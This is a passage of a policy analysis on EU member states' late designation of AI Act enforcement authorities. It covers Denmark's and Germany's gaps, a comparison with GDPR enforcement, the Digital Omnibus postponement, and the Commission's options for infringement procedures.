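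On 18 November, more than fifteen months after the deadline, member states were still discussing the appointment of market surveillance authorities. They also presented their work on sandboxes, prohibited practices and AI literacy (the skills people need to use AI sensibly). The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) covers all of this in one sentence, without identifying the states that spoke or indicating whether they had finished making appointments. By then the Board had met six times since the first resource reports were due, and the Commission's March and November summaries do not mention the reports.

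## What the delays suggest about under-enforcement

In a member state without an empowered authority, no official can use the AI Act's powers to pursue a complaint. Suppose a company posts a deepfake, a realistic AI-made video of a person or event, without the label that the Act has required since 2 August 2026. A viewer can write to a ministry or to the regulator that expects to be appointed, but neither can use the Act to open a case, demand the company's records, order it to add the label or fine it.

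The authority also starts work late. A regulator can train existing staff in advance, but it will struggle to get money and posts for a task it does not yet legally have. Spain's experience suggests that recruitment can then take more than a year.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gets its powers directly from the Act, so it could use this time. Before the bans took effect in February 2025, it asked the EU's institutions to check for prohibited practices and stop any they found, as Wiewiórowski told the parliamentarians. No institution reported any. The EDPS also mapped the institutions' potentially high-risk systems and found the most in policing, border and justice work, and in employment. The institutions took part voluntarily and assessed themselves, so the results may be incomplete, but the EDPS now knows where to look first.

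Most of these problems end when a state passes its law and the authority fills its posts. A company that is still posting unlabelled deepfakes then answers to a supervisor. But some effects may last. States generally cannot impose penalties that did not exist at the time of the conduct, so some breaches from the gap may never be punished. Companies that saw no supervisor may also have put off complying. Still, under-enforcement depends on how authorities behave once they have their powers, so a gap of a year or two does not by itself amount to it.

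### Denmark's partial law

Denmark was one of only two states known to have passed an implementing law in time, yet a year later it had no supervisor for the transparency rules. The previous government had introduced a bill on supervision, but it lapsed because of the parliamentary election in March 2026. In a report by the news agency Ritzau, published by B.T. on 6 August, the digital ministry said it was still working on designating authorities and expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the coming parliamentary year.

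Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, objected that the rules already bound companies and public bodies and were not symbolic, yet a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry objected that companies cannot put off compliance until the "coming parliamentary year", so they should be able to expect an authority that can administer the rules and advise on them. Business groups do not usually ask for more supervision, so his objection is fairly good evidence that the gap causes problems for companies too.

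The narrow scope of Denmark's 2025 law explains the country's position. The digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, presented the bill to parliament in *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (2025) as a framework for supervising prohibited AI practices. The bill named the Agency for Digital Government, the Data Protection Agency and the Court Administration as market surveillance authorities. They could demand information, carry out inspections and issue temporary bans, and breaches could lead to fines. The Agency for Digital Government would also be the notifying authority and single point of contact.

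Stage Olsen planned a second bill for the rest of the Act. When the banking association Finans Danmark asked why the financial supervisor was not on the list, the ministry replied that the next bill would name further authorities, according to its summary of the public consultation, *Høringsnotat om forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (Digitaliseringsministeriet, 2024).

Trackers could therefore rate Denmark as ready. The Future of Life Institute checks whether a state has designated each kind of authority, and Denmark had, although its market surveillance authorities could enforce only the bans. Cullen International's *Few EU countries have yet designated authorities to enforce new EU rules* (2025) put Denmark among just four states that had designated or proposed authorities for the AI Act and two EU data laws. PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation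 legislation*, a trade press article, called the law "comprehensive". B.T. made the opposite error, reporting that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor when it had one for the bans.

Other states rated "clear" may have similar gaps, so the nine in the June 2026 count are better understood as having at least some legally empowered authorities than as being able to enforce the whole Act.

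### Germany's year without a supervisor

Until July 2026, Germany had no designated authority even to enforce the Act's bans. Days after the August 2025 deadline, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, urged the federal government to act quickly. Kroet quotes him as saying that companies and public authorities lacked a binding contact for their questions, and that this also put Germany at a disadvantage as a place for AI innovation. Fuchs had an institutional interest, because data protection authorities expected to supervise some areas themselves.

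The Federation of German Consumer Organisations warned that, without supervision, companies could use AI to manipulate people or exploit their weaknesses, for example by analysing callers' voices in real time in call centres. It did not document a case of this. Lina Ehrig, the federation's head of digital policy, wanted an authority that would watch for such practices and act against violations.

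Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) supervises five of the original bans, including those on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, according to its guidance, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. In September 2026 the agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first checks on prohibited practices, which covered telemarketing among other industries. Denmark could therefore check an industry close to the one that worried German consumer groups, at a time when Germany for the most part had no authority with the power to do so. The Danish agency completed these checks about thirteen months after receiving its powers, which gives a rough idea of when late states might reach the same point.

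### What the GDPR comparison supports

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, also depends on national authorities. Critics have complained that these authorities have thin resources and handle cross-border cases slowly. A late start cannot explain much of this, because most of the authorities already existed under earlier law. In a Stanford Law School working paper, Zhou (2025) attributes the GDPR's inconsistent application, inefficient enforcement and limited deterrence partly to its reliance on decentralised national authorities.

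Zhou expects similar problems under the AI Act, but notes that authorities may use their resources better because the rules for general-purpose models are enforced centrally and the Act focuses on higher risks. The comparison supports the prediction of under-enforcement but weakens the argument that delay will cause it. If authorities that were in place from the first day still enforced too little, the AI Act could have been under-enforced even if all 27 states had met the deadline.

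Slovenia provides a closer precedent for missing powers. Its data protection authority could not impose the GDPR's fines until a national law took effect in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the GDPR began to apply. The authority had staff and could inspect companies, so enforcement was weaker but did not stop. Slovenia was quicker with its AI Act law, which took effect about three months after the deadline.

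The Danish government also reads the AI Act as requiring less independence than the GDPR does. Danske Advokater, the trade association of Danish law firms, wanted the Agency for Digital Government to have the same independence as the Data Protection Agency. Denmark's digital ministry (Digitaliseringsministeriet) replied that the government could not instruct the agency in individual cases or influence its priorities. But it added that the AI Act, unlike the GDPR, does not require an authority to choose and control its own staff. If other governments read the Act this way, placing a supervisor within a ministry's organisation could be a lasting weakness that earlier designation would not have prevented.

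In *What should be the role of DPAs*, Joanna Mazur of the University of Warsaw finds that most data protection authorities have experience of enforcing data protection rules in cases about automated decision-making, and argues that they are well suited to overseeing high-risk AI. Several states have nevertheless given the main role to telecoms, consumer or cybersecurity bodies, which may have other useful skills but probably have less experience of judging decisions about individuals.

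Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company active in several states deals mainly with the authority in the state of its main establishment. A company can therefore gain from forum shopping, which means settling where the regulator is slow or lenient. Marcelin contrasts this with the AI Act, which has no equivalent lead authority for systems under national supervision. If a vendor of hiring software moves its head office to a state without an authority, the Italian authority can still act against the software sold in Italy.

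Vendors could still exploit weak supervision in other ways, such as concentrating their sales in states where nobody checks. A maker of biometric systems could also look for a lenient certifier, because a certificate from one member state is valid in all of them. Authorities might each wait for another to investigate the same product. The Act partly addresses this by requiring them to inform the Commission and the other states of any measures they take, as the European Commission explains on its market surveillance page. One active authority can therefore alert the rest, but a state without an empowered authority cannot act on the warning.

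### Reasons to expect less damage

The delay in naming authorities did less immediate harm because the largest part of their work has not begun. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest. The workload will then grow gradually, because high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

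But extra time helps only if governments use it. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Omnibus changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels only gave itself more time. Her criticism is about the rules, but it also applies to the authorities, since the Omnibus set no new deadline for designating them. The exemption for older systems also means that some hiring software may never be subject to the high-risk rules, however well prepared the authority is.

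The postponement does not cover the bans or the transparency duties. A further ban, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, began to apply on 2 December 2026. National authorities would normally supervise a small company that builds such an app on someone else's model. In a state without an authority, a victim cannot get the app withdrawn through a national AI Act case, but may still be able to go to the police, because the same conduct can break criminal law.

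Another reason for optimism is that most of the chosen bodies already regulate something else. *The AI Act's enforcement gap*, an article by Króliński for Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, reports that Poland is unlike almost every other member state in planning a new authority. An existing regulator has inspectors, lawyers and procedures, but it still needs a law giving it the new powers. Denmark's Agency for Digital Government was already policing the bans, but could not take on the transparency rules without one.

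Existing regulators can act under their own laws in the meantime. Wiewiórowski stressed that data protection authorities keep all their GDPR powers over AI that processes personal data, whether or not their state has chosen them as authorities under the AI Act. According to Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* (2026), they have already used these powers to investigate and take corrective action against users of technologies such as biometric identification, and in some cases to fine them.

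A data protection authority could fill part of the gap by asking whether the hiring vendor handled applicants' data lawfully and fairly. But it could not enforce the AI Act's requirements for technical documentation or, in most cases, the duty to tell users they are talking to a chatbot.

The Omnibus also reduced national authorities' work by making the AI Office solely responsible for certain systems, chiefly those whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model. The change has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The AI Office can act on complaints about these systems, so a Danish user of a large developer's own chatbot can complain to it about missing transparency notices. National authorities remain responsible for a company that posts an unlabelled deepfake,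 unless the company belongs to the same group as the provider of the AI system it used.

The AI Office still needs national authorities for some of its own cases. Under the amended Act:

- national authorities must give it the help it needs, including with inspections on their territory;
- if a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must assist, and call in the police where appropriate;
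- the AI Office can ask a national authority to investigate on its behalf, under national law;
- a national authority must assist when an investigation involves access to a public body's data or AI system.

A late state can therefore hold up some central investigations as well as its own. The AI Office is also short of people for a job of this size in at least one important area. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

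### Whether the Commission can force states to act

The Commission's legal remedy is an infringement procedure. It first sends the government a letter of formal notice, usually with two months to reply. If the reply does not satisfy it, the Commission sends a reasoned opinion that describes the breach and sets a deadline for ending it. It can then refer the state to the EU Court of Justice. The Commission can choose whether to start a procedure, as it wrote that it "may" do so against a state that failed to designate a market surveillance authority.

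The Commission is willing to pursue many governments at once. In September 2026 it sent letters to nearly all member states over late national laws on energy, pollution and human trafficking, as The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reported. Those cases concerned directives, for which the Court can impose a financial penalty in its first judgment if a state has not notified the Commission of its national law. The AI Act is a regulation, so the Court could at first only declare that a state had broken the law, and the Commission would have to bring a second case to get a penalty.

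The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is a closer comparison because it is also a regulation. States had to name and empower a coordinator for it by 17 February 2024. The Commission opened its first cases that April, and on 7 May 2025 it decided to refer Czechia, Cyprus, Poland, Portugal and Spain to the Court. Poland had not named a coordinator, while the other four had named one without giving it the necessary powers.

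If the Commission had moved as fast as it did over the Digital Services Act, it would have sent the first letters over the AI Act around October 2025 and made the first referrals about a year later. No infringement procedure over Article 70 was publicly known by early December 2026. A case may have escaped notice because the Commission announces many at a time, but a campaign as large as the earlier one probably would not have. The Commission may have found it awkward to pursue governments while proposing to postpone the rules they were meant to enforce, though it has not given this as a reason.

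Four of the five states that the Commission referred to court over the Digital Services Act lacked a "clear" rating for the AI Act in June 2026, as did two-thirds of all member states. The overlap is therefore little evidence that the same governments are always late. The threat of a judgment may make little difference to a state that expects to pass its law within a year. In the Digital Services Act cases, almost fifteen months passed between the deadline and the Commission's decision to go to court, and the Court then needs time to rule.

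### Enforcement so far

The Danish checks are the clearest example of a national authority using AI Act powers. Hamburg's authority had questioned Meta about its AI tools in 2025, but it had not been designated under the Act. Other authorities may have opened cases without announcing them, since member states discussed their work on prohibited practices at the AI Board's November meeting. No national fine under the Act seems to have become public by early December.

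The lack of fines is weak evidence of under-enforcement at this stage. States could penalise breaches of the bans from August 2025, but only once they had adopted penalty rules, and the transparency duties had applied for only four months. An investigation that began on the first day could easily still be under way, and authorities often prefer advice and warnings to fines when rules are new.

The Commission has been more visible. It has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and how the companies have changed their practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, have urged EU leaders to ensure that evaluations, fines and market withdrawals follow if necessary. These requests concern the most powerful models, which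 the Commission supervises itself, so they are little evidence of whether a national authority would act on a complaint about hiring software.
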